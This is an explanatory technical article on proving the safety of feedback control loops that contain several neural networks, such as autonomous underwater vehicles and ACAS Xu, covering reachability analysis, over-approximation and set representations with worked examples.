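# Verifying the safety of control loops that contain several neural networks, with autonomous underwater vehicles as the example

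## What is a control loop with several neural networks, and what would it mean to prove it safe?

A neural network control system is a feedback loop that consists of a physical object, called the plant, and at least one neural network. Engineers have built such loops for cars, drones, aircraft collision avoidance and autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are submarine robots that steer themselves. They are also called unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs).

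Networks are attractive in these roles because they can learn a control rule that nobody knows how to write down, which also makes them hard to certify. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that aviation standards expect engineers to turn a safety requirement into a full specification for each item of software, then show that each item meets its specification. For a trained network, the specification is usually a set of example data, which leaves nearly all possible inputs unspecified. One way around this is to prove that the loop as a whole is safe, meaning that a vehicle starting from any state in a given range hits nothing within a given time. Many loops contain more than one network, and the proof has to cover all of them.

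### One control step of an underwater vehicle

An AUV inspecting a pipeline may have an obstacle in its path. Its sonar sends out sound and records the echoes. A first component turns the echoes into the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle would come if it held its course. A second component, the controller, computes raw steering values from these two numbers. A third rescales the raw values into a heading change and a speed. The vehicle carries out this command for about a second, then the sonar pings again from its new position. Each such pass is a control step. *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020) verified a loop in which all three components are neural networks.

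The state $x(k)$ is the list of numbers that describes the plant at step $k$, for instance position, heading and speed. The command $u(k)$ is what the controller orders at that step. The plant, for the purposes of a proof, is an equation that gives the next state from these two:

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).$$

In the simplest case $f$ is linear, so $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ with constant matrices $A$ and $B$. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues fitted a model of this form to their vehicle. Other plants need differential equations, because a vehicle keeps moving between commands. The usual convention is then to hold each command constant until the next step.

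A feedforward network is a function that passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction only. In the notation of Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, slightly adapted, each layer computes

$$v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} v^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $v^{(0)}$ is the input, the weights $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$ are constants that training has fixed, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The last layer leaves $\sigma$ out. The commonest choice for $\sigma$ in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Clavière and colleagues give a tiny example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. For the inputs 1 and 2, the first hidden neuron computes $\max(0, -1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 + 5) = 12$ and the second $\max(0, 3 \cdot 1 - 8 \cdot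 2 + 6) = 0$. The output is $-0.5 \cdot 12 + 1 \cdot 0 + 2 = -4$. Nothing in this is random or mysterious, and anyone can compute the output for one given input. The difficulty starts when the question is about every input in a range, because each neuron may be on its zero side for some of those inputs and on its positive side for others.

### Four ways to put several networks in a loop

The AUV's three networks stand in series, each taking the previous one's output. If $S$ is the sonar network, $F$ the controller and $N$ the network that rescales, then

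$$u(k) = N(F(S(y(k)))),$$

where $y(k)$ is the part of the state on which the sonar reading depends. Cameras lead to the same wiring. A proof needs a mathematical description of every component in the loop, and no formula gives the image that a camera will record from a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) therefore puts an image-generating network in the camera's place and joins it to the control network. Two feedforward networks joined end to end make one longer feedforward network, so existing tools can take the pair as a single object. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) follows the same plan with a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. A generator of this kind is a surrogate network: a network that imitates a component too hard to analyse. Two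 of the AUV's three networks are surrogates as well, and only its controller is the original.

Networks can also run in parallel and feed one controller. The simulated AUV in the 2020 study has a forward-looking sonar and a side-scan sonar, and readings from both go into the controller's inputs. If each sonar had its own perception network, $P_1$ and $P_2$, the command would be $u(k) = F(P_1(x(k)), P_2(x(k)))$. Both networks would respond to the same vehicle in the same place, so their outputs would vary together.

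In a third arrangement, the loop has several networks and runs one of them at each step. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its original lookup tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, and a proposed replacement compresses them into 45 small networks totaling about 3 megabytes. Which network runs depends on the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine intervals). The command at one step therefore helps determine which network computes the next, so the state has to include the last command as well as the positions and speeds. VerticalCAS, a related benchmark that advises on climbing and descending, similarly switches between nine networks.

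Finally, the plant's equation may be a network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) studies robots that push objects, a kind of motion that is hard to describe with good equations. It replaces $f$ with a network trained to predict the next state from the present state and the action. Unlike the other networks, this one describes the machine rather than being part of it, so if it predicts badly, a correct proof may not apply to the real robot.

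A loop can combine any of these arrangements. For example, it could have two perception networks side by side, followed by a switched controller and then a learned plant.

### The safety question

Safety here means staying out of a set of unsafe states, $D$, up to a time limit of $K$ steps. For the AUV that must pass an obstacle, $D$ contains every position within 2 metres of the obstacle's centre. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, studied a challenge problem from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which an AUV follows a pipeline. They count the AUV as safe if for the next 30 seconds it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar. A vehicle that never moved would satisfy many such rules, so specifications often also require the vehicle to reach a goal.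 *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes both requirements in its definition of a safe system.

The starting state is never known exactly, so the question concerns a set of starting states $X_0$. The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state that the system can be in after $k$ steps:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{ f(x, u(x)) : x \in R_k \},$$

where $u(x)$ is the command that the networks compute in state $x$. The loop is safe if $R_k$ and $D$ have no state in common for any $k$ from 0 to $K$. A proof up to step $K$ covers nothing after it. Nor does it cover the moments between steps, unless the method also encloses the motion there, as that of Clavière and colleagues does.

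Computing $R_k$ exactly is usually impossible. Clavière and colleagues note that for nonlinear plants the problem is undecidable whatever the controller, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set $\hat{R}_k$ that contains all of $R_k$ and possibly some states that cannot occur. If $\hat{R}_k$ does not overlap $D$, then neither does $R_k$. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe.

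A made-up example shows how a sound analysis can overestimate the set of states a vehicle can reach. A vehicle heads straight for an obstacle, and its state is just the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres. A one-neuron network sets the speed, $u(k) = \max(0,\ 0.5\,d(k) - 2)$ metres per step, and the plant is $d(k+1) = d(k) - u(k)$. The vehicle starts 10 to 12 metres away, and 2 metres or less is unsafe. It slows down as it approaches and never comes nearer than 4 metres. Suppose a crude tool computes the range of distances and the range of speeds separately, then subtracts the speeds from the distances. At the first step it pairs the smallest distance, 10 metres, with the highest speed, 4 metres per step, although the vehicle moves that fast only when it is 12 metres away.

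| Step | Distances that can occur (m) | Distances the crude tool computes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 | 7 to 8 | 6 to 9 |
| 2 | 5.5 to 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 3 | 4.75 to 5 | 1.5 to 8 |

Each range in the right-hand column contains the one in the middle column, so the tool is sound, and it proves the vehicle safe for two steps. At step 3 its range extends below 2 metres and the proof fails, though the vehicle was never in danger. According to Everett, this happens because a network's output affects its own next input, so any slack in the bounds compounds over time.

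A verification attempt can end in three ways. The loop is proved safe if the over-approximation stays clear of $D$ throughout. It is falsified if someone finds a concrete run of the model that enters $D$. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which Akinwande and colleagues stress does not imply that the system is unsafe. One of the four scenarios in the 2020 AUV study was inconclusive. The vehicle started within 17 metres of the obstacle and pointed towards it, and at the eleventh step the computed set overlapped the forbidden zone. Some writers merge the last two outcomes. Ruchkin and colleagues use "not verified" for a counterexample, for too much uncertainty and for a computation that ran out of time. This is reasonable if the answer is only used to decide whether a guarantee exists. The difference matters to anyone who has to repair the system, because a falsified loop needs a better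 controller, while an inconclusive one may only need a better verification tool.

All three outcomes occur in practice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which research groups run their tools on a shared set of neural network control systems. One tool, CORA, verified 14 of 23 problem instances (one only for a smaller starting set), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown.

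### Why simulation and single-network checks fall short

The easiest way to look for safety violations is to simulate the loop from many starting states. One run that violates the safety requirement is enough to prove the loop unsafe, provided that the violation is not just a numerical error. CORA searches for violations with random simulations, and when it finds one, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds to rule out such an error. Runs without a violation prove very little, because the starting set contains infinitely many states. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the search for counterexamples as effective at finding bugs but without any guarantee when it finds none. The AUV model has eight state variables, so a grid of only ten values per variable would require a hundred million runs, and it could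 still miss a narrow band of unsafe starting states between the grid points.

One of CORA's two "unknown" results came from a spacecraft-docking problem in which the simulated runs look stable for the whole 40 seconds, but the computed reachable set grows explosively. The runs suggest that the loop may well be safe, but more runs could not prove it. Simulation can, however, use a much more detailed model than a proof can. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had a detailed simulator of their vehicle and could run it freely, but to prove anything they had to replace most of it with simpler parts.

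Checking each network alone is also not enough to prove the loop safe. The methods for doing so are more mature than those for whole loops, and Sasaki and colleagues note that most verification research still concerns networks in isolation. Such a check proves that a network's outputs have a certain property for every input in a given range. One typical property for ACAS Xu requires a turn command whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But this property covers only a single run of the network, not how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the system will advise a second later.

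The one-neuron vehicle also shows that no fact about the network alone can determine whether the loop is safe. Its network always commands a stop at 4 metres or less, and with the original plant the vehicle is safe. But if each command takes effect one step late, and the vehicle starts at 12 metres already moving at 4 metres per step, its successive distances are 12, 8, 4 and 2 metres. The last of these is in the unsafe zone, although the network is unchanged.

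This worry has proved real for ACAS Xu. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an instant response to every command and an intruder that only flies straight, and still found encounters that end in a collision. The prototype cannot be considered safe under real conditions because it fails even under these ideal ones.

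When a loop contains several networks, checking each one separately may also fail to prove the whole loop safe. A proof about the controller might assume that the distance it receives is accurate to within a metre, while the proof about the sonar network shows only that its error stays below three metres. Both proofs can be correct, but together they don't guarantee that the vehicle is safe, because the sonar error may be larger than the controller proof allows.

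## What becomes harder when there is more than one network in the loop?

A loop with three neural networks is in principle no harder to verify than a loop with one deep network, because networks joined end to end make one longer network. The difficulty comes from how people analyse such loops. Many tools compute the possible outputs of one component, enclose them in a simple set and pass that set to the next component, which loses information. Joining all the components first keeps the information but gives the tool a much larger object to analyse. Proving properties of each component separately is another option, but it has its own problems.

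### Relations between signals get lost

In a small made-up loop, the state is a single number $x$ that starts somewhere between $-r$ and $r$. Network 1 turns it into two signals,

$$a = x, \qquad b = \max(0, x),$$

and network 2 computes the command from them:

$$u = \max(0, a) - b.$$

Because $a$ equals $x$, the two terms cancel and $u$ is always 0. The plant is $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$, so the state halves at every step.

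Now suppose a tool represents the signals between the two networks as a box, with one interval for each signal. The signal $a$ lies between $-r$ and $r$, and $b$ lies between 0 and $r$. Both intervals are exact, but the box also contains pairs that network 1 never produces, such as $a = r$ with $b = 0$. For that pair network 2 returns $r$, and for $a = -r$ with $b = r$ it returns $-r$. The tool's bounds therefore allow any $u$ in $[-r, r]$ and a next state as far as $0.5r + r = 1.5r$ from zero. With $r = 1$, the half-widths change as follows.

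| Step | True half-width | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |

After five steps the computed interval is 243 times too wide, even though the tool found the tightest possible output range for each network taken alone. A more precise tool for single networks therefore wouldn't help. The whole error comes from a lost dependency where the networks connect. The box there records the range of $a$ and the range of $b$, but not that one determines the other. The same arithmetic applies to two perception networks side by side if one outputs $a$ and the other $b$.

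In the AUV loop, a box at each connection between components would lose the relation between the values passed there, because a box bounds each value separately. The distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach both depend on the vehicle's position and motion, so only some pairs of values can occur together. The same is true of the controller's four raw values, and of the final heading change and speed.

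Lost dependency also affects loops with only one network. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warned that simply combining a tool for the plant with a tool for the network leads to severe overestimation. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested a machine with four state variables and one controller network of 300 neurons, starting each variable in an interval only 0.01 wide. The analysis broke down after two control steps when they passed just the range of the controller's output to the plant, but ran for more than 20 when they described the output as a polynomial in the network's inputs plus a bounded error.

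Each network added to a loop creates more connections where a verifier might enclose the signal in a simple set. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) consider loops in which the plant model, the measurement and the controller may all be networks. They prove that, for a wide class of verification methods, enclosing an intermediate signal this way can never tighten the final bound and may loosen it, whether the signal runs between two layers, two networks or two control steps. The class excludes at least one common method, a forward version of linear bound propagation, which bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs. In one of their tests, that method gave tighter bounds when they enclosed the state after every step.

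The same work gives an idea of how much computation it takes to avoid the enclosures. Chen and colleagues trained a single network to imitate a cart balancing a pole, together with the cart's controller. The bounds from step-by-step analysis soon became too loose to use, and they show only 8 steps. Treating all the steps as one long network gave informative bounds for 30 steps, but the first 8 took 161 seconds of solver time, compared with 3 seconds for step-by-step analysis. They then tried a loop with two networks, a controller and a learned correction to the plant's equations, and the bounds from both approaches became too loose after three steps. This drop can't be attributed to the extra network alone, because they had also switched to a cruder method and added a disturbance.

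*POLAR-Express* (2023) concludes that tight sets require tracking dependencies round the whole loop and across steps. Some tools do this, for instance by keeping the linear relations between components, as in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023).

### The pieces multiply

A tool can also compute the sets exactly instead of using boxes. A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches between zero and positive output, so an exact analysis cuts the input set where neurons switch and computes the linear image of each piece. In the made-up loop, the analysis of network 1 cuts the interval at $x = 0$. The left piece becomes the pairs $(x, 0)$ and the right piece becomes the pairs $(x, x)$. Network 2 returns exactly 0 on both, so the error disappears.

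Every further network multiplies the factor by which the number of pieces grows at each control step. Suppose a sonar network splits a set into up to 4 pieces, the controller splits each of these into up to 3, and the rescaling network splits each result into up to 2. One control step then produces up to $4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 24$ pieces. Each piece is a starting set for the next step, so five steps produce up to $24^5$, or about 8 million. With the four-way split alone, the count would still grow from step to step, but it would be at most $4^5 = 1{,}024$ after five steps.

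These figures are upper limits, because a piece is not split if it lies on one side of every boundary, and boundaries can coincide. In the made-up loop, network 2 has a boundary at $a = 0$, where network 1 has already split the set, so the loop has two pieces per step at the start rather than four. Small sets also cross fewer boundaries than large ones.

In the AUV study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that the number of sets increased quickly over time, even though each state variable started within 0.0001 of its estimated value. A set can split at any hidden neuron. Their three networks have 70, 64 and 50 of these, and nearly two thirds of the total are in the two surrogates. To keep the number of sets down, they enclosed all the sets in a single hull after each step.

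Replacing the pieces with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, stops their number from multiplying but again loses some of the dependency between variables. In the made-up loop, the hull of the two pieces is a triangle with corners at $(-r, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(r, r)$. Over this triangle, $u$ ranges from $-r/2$ to 0, which is narrower than the range from the box but still too wide. The two difficulties also make each other worse, because an overestimated set crosses more neuron boundaries and so splits into more pieces, which makes another hull more necessary.

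Exact analysis may be infeasible for networks that process images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) examined two loops in which a network replaces the camera and generates images for a controller. They successfully used exact analysis for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, where the two networks together have eight layers, but considered it infeasible for a car's emergency braking system because the networks were too large and used functions other than ReLU.

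### Signals between networks have no safety requirement of their own

It is easy to state a safety requirement for the vehicle's behavior, and the only one in the AUV study concerns its position relative to the obstacle. It is much less clear what to require of the four raw values that the controller sends to the rescaling network, two of which relate to heading and two to speed. No value is dangerous in itself, because its effect depends on how the rescaling network converts it and where the vehicle is at the time. The problem is milder with a single network, because its input is a measurement and its output a physical command, for which engineers can at least state limits.

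Engineers can invent requirements for the signals between components. One proof might show that the sonar network's outputs lie in a set $Y$ for every state in a set $X$. Another might show that the controller's raw values lie in a set $V$ for every input in a set $Y'$. The two proofs can be combined only if $Y$ is contained in $Y'$, and the same kind of condition must hold at every later connection between components. Because the components form a loop, the plant's next state must also lie in $X$. Otherwise the proof about the sonar network no longer applies at the next step.

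The sonar network with a three-metre error and the controller that tolerates one metre fail the first of these conditions. One repair is to prove that the sonar network is accurate to one metre, but it may not be that accurate everywhere. Another is to prove that the controller tolerates three-metre errors, but it may not, perhaps because no controller could steer safely on such readings. Whether an error bound between one and three metres would work depends on the vehicle's speed and turning circle, which neither component proof includes.

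Proofs about single components may fit together and still be too weak to show that the loop is safe. In the made-up loop, network 1 keeps $a$ between $-r$ and $r$ and $b$ between 0 and $r$, and a proof about network 2 can assume these bounds. Together, the two proofs establish only that the state stays within $1.5r$ after one step. The missing fact is $b = \max(0, a)$, a relation between two internal signals. Nobody would list it as a safety requirement, and an engineer would be unlikely to think of it without first analysing the loop as a whole. To combine component proofs into a proof about the loop, someone has to find statements about the internal signals that are true of one component, sufficient for the next and strong enough to prove the vehicle safe.

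In ACAS Xu, too, meeting the requirements for the networks does not guarantee safety in flight. Bak and Tran define a failure as a whole encounter that starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and ends with them less than 500 feet apart horizontally and with no vertical separation. No list of requirements on single runs of the networks can rule out such an encounter by itself.

Perception makes it harder still to write a requirement. Cai and colleagues give the example that a network should output "five metres" for every image of a car five metres ahead. This requirement is imprecise because the possible images depend on the weather, the look of the car and everything else on the road. They therefore restrict it to images that their generator can produce, and acknowledge that a system that is safe with those images may not be safe in the real world.

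The standard format for verification questions also lacked support for several networks until version 2.0. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users with several networks first merged them into one file. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a tool from reusing bounds when the same network appears more than once, and that the merged file differs from the files that will run in operation. Version 2.0 allows a question to refer to several networks and to their hidden layers. Users can now state a relation between two networks' signals, but they still have to know which relation is needed.

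### An earlier network's error can take a later one outside its training range

Training shapes a network's behaviour only where there are training examples. Suppose a controller was trained on distances between 0 and 50 metres. If a sonar network makes an error, the controller may receive 55 metres, or minus 1. A ReLU network then extends the linear rule it learned at the edge of its training range, although training never fitted that rule to distances outside the range.

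This can happen to a single network too, when the vehicle drifts into an unusual state or a sensor is noisy. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, note that a small change in a network's input can cause a comparatively large change in its output, and that disturbances can accumulate in a closed loop. An earlier network adds another source of error. Random noise varies from one sonar ping to the next, so some of it averages out, but a network is a fixed function that makes the same error whenever it receives the same input. If the vehicle stays in a region the network learned badly, the errors may therefore push it in the same direction step after step.

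The edge of the sonar's range is one place where the AUV's controller could receive unfamiliar inputs. When the sonar detects no obstacle, the controller receives a constant in place of both the distance and the closest point of approach. Its inputs therefore jump at the moment of detection. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so a network that imitated this rule would have to output values in between, which the controller may never have received in training.

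A proof about the whole loop covers cases where the controller receives inputs unlike its training data. The proof is based on the networks' weights, not the training data, so the reachable set includes whatever command the controller gives in response to such inputs. These inputs may make the loop unsafe, but the proof remains valid. Separate component proofs are more likely to miss these cases, because a proof about the controller covers only the input range someone chose for it, and that range may well match the training data.

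Over-approximation also creates inputs that never occur, such as the pair $a = r$, $b = 0$ in the made-up loop. A sound tool must include the later network's response to every such pair in the box. Training never constrained these responses, so they can be extreme, and the resulting bounds may be far looser than the size of the box suggests.

### When feedback shrinks the errors and when it amplifies them

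Whether all this ruins a proof depends largely on what one pass round the loop does to an existing error. In a simplified picture, let $e_k$ be the excess width of the computed set at step $k$. Each pass stretches or shrinks the old excess by a factor $g$ and adds some new slack $s$:

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + s.$$

If $g$ is below 1, the excess settles at $s/(1-g)$. If $g$ is exactly 1, it grows by $s$ at every step, and if $g$ is above 1, it grows exponentially. For example, if $s = 0.1$ and the excess starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.2 with $g = 0.5$, but it passes 11 after ten steps with $g = 1.5$.

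Several networks in series can raise $g$ because their stretching factors multiply. If each of three networks can double an error, the command may, in the worst case, be off by eight times the original error. The networks may partly cancel each other's effects, and in the made-up loop they cancel completely.

A good controller pushes the true $g$ below 1, because it steers the vehicle right when it is too far left. The analysis captures this benefit only if it keeps the link between position and steering. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that contains no neural network. Its two state variables decay to zero even without control, and a simple linear controller speeds up the decay. The task is to find a box that the state never leaves. Suppose the second variable is at its upper limit $\xi$ and the first is at zero. The controller would then command $-3\xi$, but a method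 that uses only the controller's output range must also allow $+3\xi$, the command for the opposite edge. The natural decay contributes $-2\xi$, so in the analysis the variable can move outwards at a rate of $\xi$. The same happens for every size of box, so the method finds none that works, although the loop is stable and suitable boxes exist. Jafarpour and colleagues describe such a method as treating the controller as an adversary.

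The two loops that Cai and colleagues tested show how much depends on $g$. Their baseline method computes the range of possible commands for each cell of a grid of states, without recording which state leads to which command. It then rounds the resulting set outwards to whole cells. For the taxiing aircraft, which started up to 10 metres from the centre of the runway, the computed sets still shrank and settled after 22 seconds. The final set covered 661 cells, 175% more than the 240 cells with their best method. Because the controller kept steering the aircraft back to the centre, the lost information only made the final set wider.

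In the emergency braking system, by contrast, nothing pushes the car back once it has moved closer to the obstacle, so an error in the distance never shrinks. A car moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but outward rounding adds the whole next grid cell, which is 0.6 metres long, to the computed set. A computed set that starts almost 60 metres away can therefore reach the obstacle in about five seconds, while the real car has hardly moved. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every step, they could not prove a single starting cell safe, even though they had kept the link between states and commands within each step. Analysing three steps at a time let them prove 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations had found 3,463 unsafe, and the other 3,868 remained inconclusive.

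Running the controller less often also made it much easier to verify, because the car then moves further between roundings. Reducing the rate from 20 to 5 commands per second raised the number of cells that simulation showed to be unsafe by only 4.4%, while the inconclusive share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% of all cells.

In loops that blend several controllers, the analysis can also fail abruptly when a set grows too wide. These loops may use a gate, a smooth function that shifts weight from one controller to another as the state crosses a boundary. Many tools replace the gate with a Taylor polynomial, which matches it closely at the centre of the current set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that this works only up to a certain width. For a set centred on the boundary, the half-width limit is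 $\pi\tau$, where $\tau$ measures how gradual the gate is, so sharper gates have lower limits. With $\tau = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.31, and raising the polynomial's degree does not increase it. Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the gate across the whole set, have no such limit, and using them changed the results for some of Xie and Alanwar's test problems from unknown to proven.

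## How do tools compute what one network and one vehicle model can do?

Every analysis of a whole loop requires computing which outputs a network can give for a set of inputs and which states the plant can reach from a set of starting states under a set of commands. How tight these results are depends first on how the tool represents sets.

### Four ways to write down a set

A box gives each variable its own interval:

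$$\{x : l_i \le x_i \le h_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

A box takes two numbers per variable and is exact when the variables are independent. But even a linear layer usually turns the box into a shape whose sides don't line up with the axes, so the tool has to enclose the result in a larger box.

A zonotope starts from a centre $c$ and adds vectors $g_j$, each with a weight that can take any value between $-1$ and 1:

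$$\Big\{c + \sum_j \beta_j g_j : -1 \le \beta_j \le 1\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Multiplying $c$ and every $g_j$ by a linear layer's weight matrix and adding the bias to $c$ gives another zonotope, which is exactly the layer's output set. The range of a variable is also easy to compute, since it extends from $c_i$ by the sum of the $|g_{ij}|$ in both directions. The weakness of zonotopes is that they must be symmetric about their centres, so if a ReLU boundary cuts one in two, the pieces are usually not zonotopes.

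A star set allows any linear constraints on the weights:

$$\Big\{c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i : C\alpha \le d\Big\}.$$

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that stars can represent every bounded convex polyhedron. A linear layer changes only $c$ and the $v_i$, and a cut only adds one constraint, so both steps take little computation. Finding the range of a variable takes more, because the tool must solve two linear programs (optimisation problems in which the objective and constraints are linear). A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$.

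Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the weights. In the notation of Xie and Alanwar, slightly adapted, the set is

$$\Big\{c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_l \alpha_l^{E_{li}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j : -1 \le \alpha_l, \beta_j \le 1\Big\},$$

where the exponents $E_{li}$ are whole numbers and the second sum is an ordinary zonotope that holds the accumulated errors. For instance, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ form an arc of a parabola, which no box, zonotope or star can represent exactly. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced a compact form in which the cost of every operation is at most polynomial. Multiplication still creates new terms, so tools have to simplify the set from time to time, which loosens it. Polynomial functions map these sets exactly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, is harder to handle. Xie and Alanwar prove that its graph over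 an interval is not a polynomial zonotope of any degree, so a tool that tracks the sigmoid's input and output together can only enclose them.

### One linear layer and one ReLU by hand

Suppose an AUV has to follow a straight track. Its state is its offset to the right of the track, $x_1$, in metres, and its sideways speed, $x_2$, in metres per step. Both start between $-1$ and 1. Written as a star, the set of starting states has centre $(0,0)$, basis vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the constraints $-1 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 1$.

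A linear layer computes the offset the vehicle would have one step later, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, and leaves the speed unchanged, $z_2 = x_2$. The basis vectors become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the constraints stay the same. The new star is a parallelogram with corners $(-2,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$.

A ReLU then turns the first value into a thruster command, $u = \max(0, z_1)$, which pushes the vehicle back if it is about to be right of the track. Since $z_1$ can have either sign, the exact method splits the star:

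- On the positive side it adds the constraint $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$. The ReLU changes nothing there, and the result is a triangle with corners $(0,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$.
- On the negative side it adds $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$ and sets the first coordinate to zero, so the basis vectors become $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The result is the line segment from $(0,-1)$ to $(0,1)$.

Together the two stars contain exactly the pairs of command and speed that can occur. The same procedure works for other piecewise linear functions, which *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) covers in detail.

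With $N$ neurons, the exact method can produce up to $2^N$ stars, but it usually produces far fewer. For one ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars. They then tested a requirement that the network violates, and 60 of the stars reached the forbidden outputs. Each output star uses the same weights as the input set, so its constraints also identify the inputs that led to it. This gave them a description of every violating input in about a second, whereas simulation would have found only examples.

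To avoid the split, a tool can treat the ReLU's output as a new weight, $\alpha_3$, and constrain it. If the input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $h > 0$, the constraints are

$$\alpha_3 \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_3 \ge z, \qquad \alpha_3 \le \frac{h(z-l)}{h-l}.$$

These three lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Here $l = -2$ and $h = 2$, so the last constraint is $\alpha_3 \le z_1/2 + 1$. The resulting single star is a quadrilateral with corners $(0,-1)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Its area is 3, compared with 2 for the exact set. The extra corner $(1,-1)$ represents a command of 1 while the vehicle moves left at full speed. This cannot happen, because the predicted offset is then never positive. But each neuron that may switch adds only one weight and three constraints, instead of doubling the number of stars.

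### The same ReLU with linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps only one line below the ReLU and one above it:

$$\lambda z_1 \le \max(0, z_1) \le z_1/2 + 1,$$

where $\lambda$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the method works backwards from the quantity of interest. To see this in the example, suppose the thruster lowers the sideways speed by $u$ and the vehicle then drifts for one step. The plant is

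$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2 - u, \qquad x_2' = x_2 - u.$$

For an upper bound on the next offset, the command has a minus sign, so the method replaces it with its lower line:

$$x_1' \le (1-\lambda)(x_1 + x_2) \le 2(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the bound is 0, which is exact. With $\lambda = 0$ it is 2. For the lower bound on the command itself, $u \ge \lambda(x_1 + x_2) \ge -2\lambda$, the best choice is instead $\lambda = 0$. In a deeper network, the method would next substitute the previous linear layer, replace that layer's ReLUs with lines in the same way, and continue until only the inputs were left. The signs of the final coefficients then determine which corner of the input box gives the extreme value.

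The table compares the bounds for the command and the next state. The zonotope method encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram between the lines $z_1/2$ and $z_1/2 + 1$. The last row uses separate intervals for the command, the speed and the predicted offset.

| Method | Command $u$ | Next offset $x_1'$ | Next speed $x_2'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, two stars | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Single star | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 1 |
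| Linear bounds, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, $\lambda = 1$ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 1 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 2 | −2 to 1 | −2 to 1 |
| Boxes | 0 to 2 | −4 to 2 | −3 to 1 |

The single star gets the first two columns right because it keeps both lower lines. Linear bounds can match it, but only with a different $\lambda$ for each column. Modern CROWN-family tools adjust $\lambda$ for each neuron to suit the property being checked. Neither method gets the lowest speed right, because both include the impossible corner $(1,-1)$.

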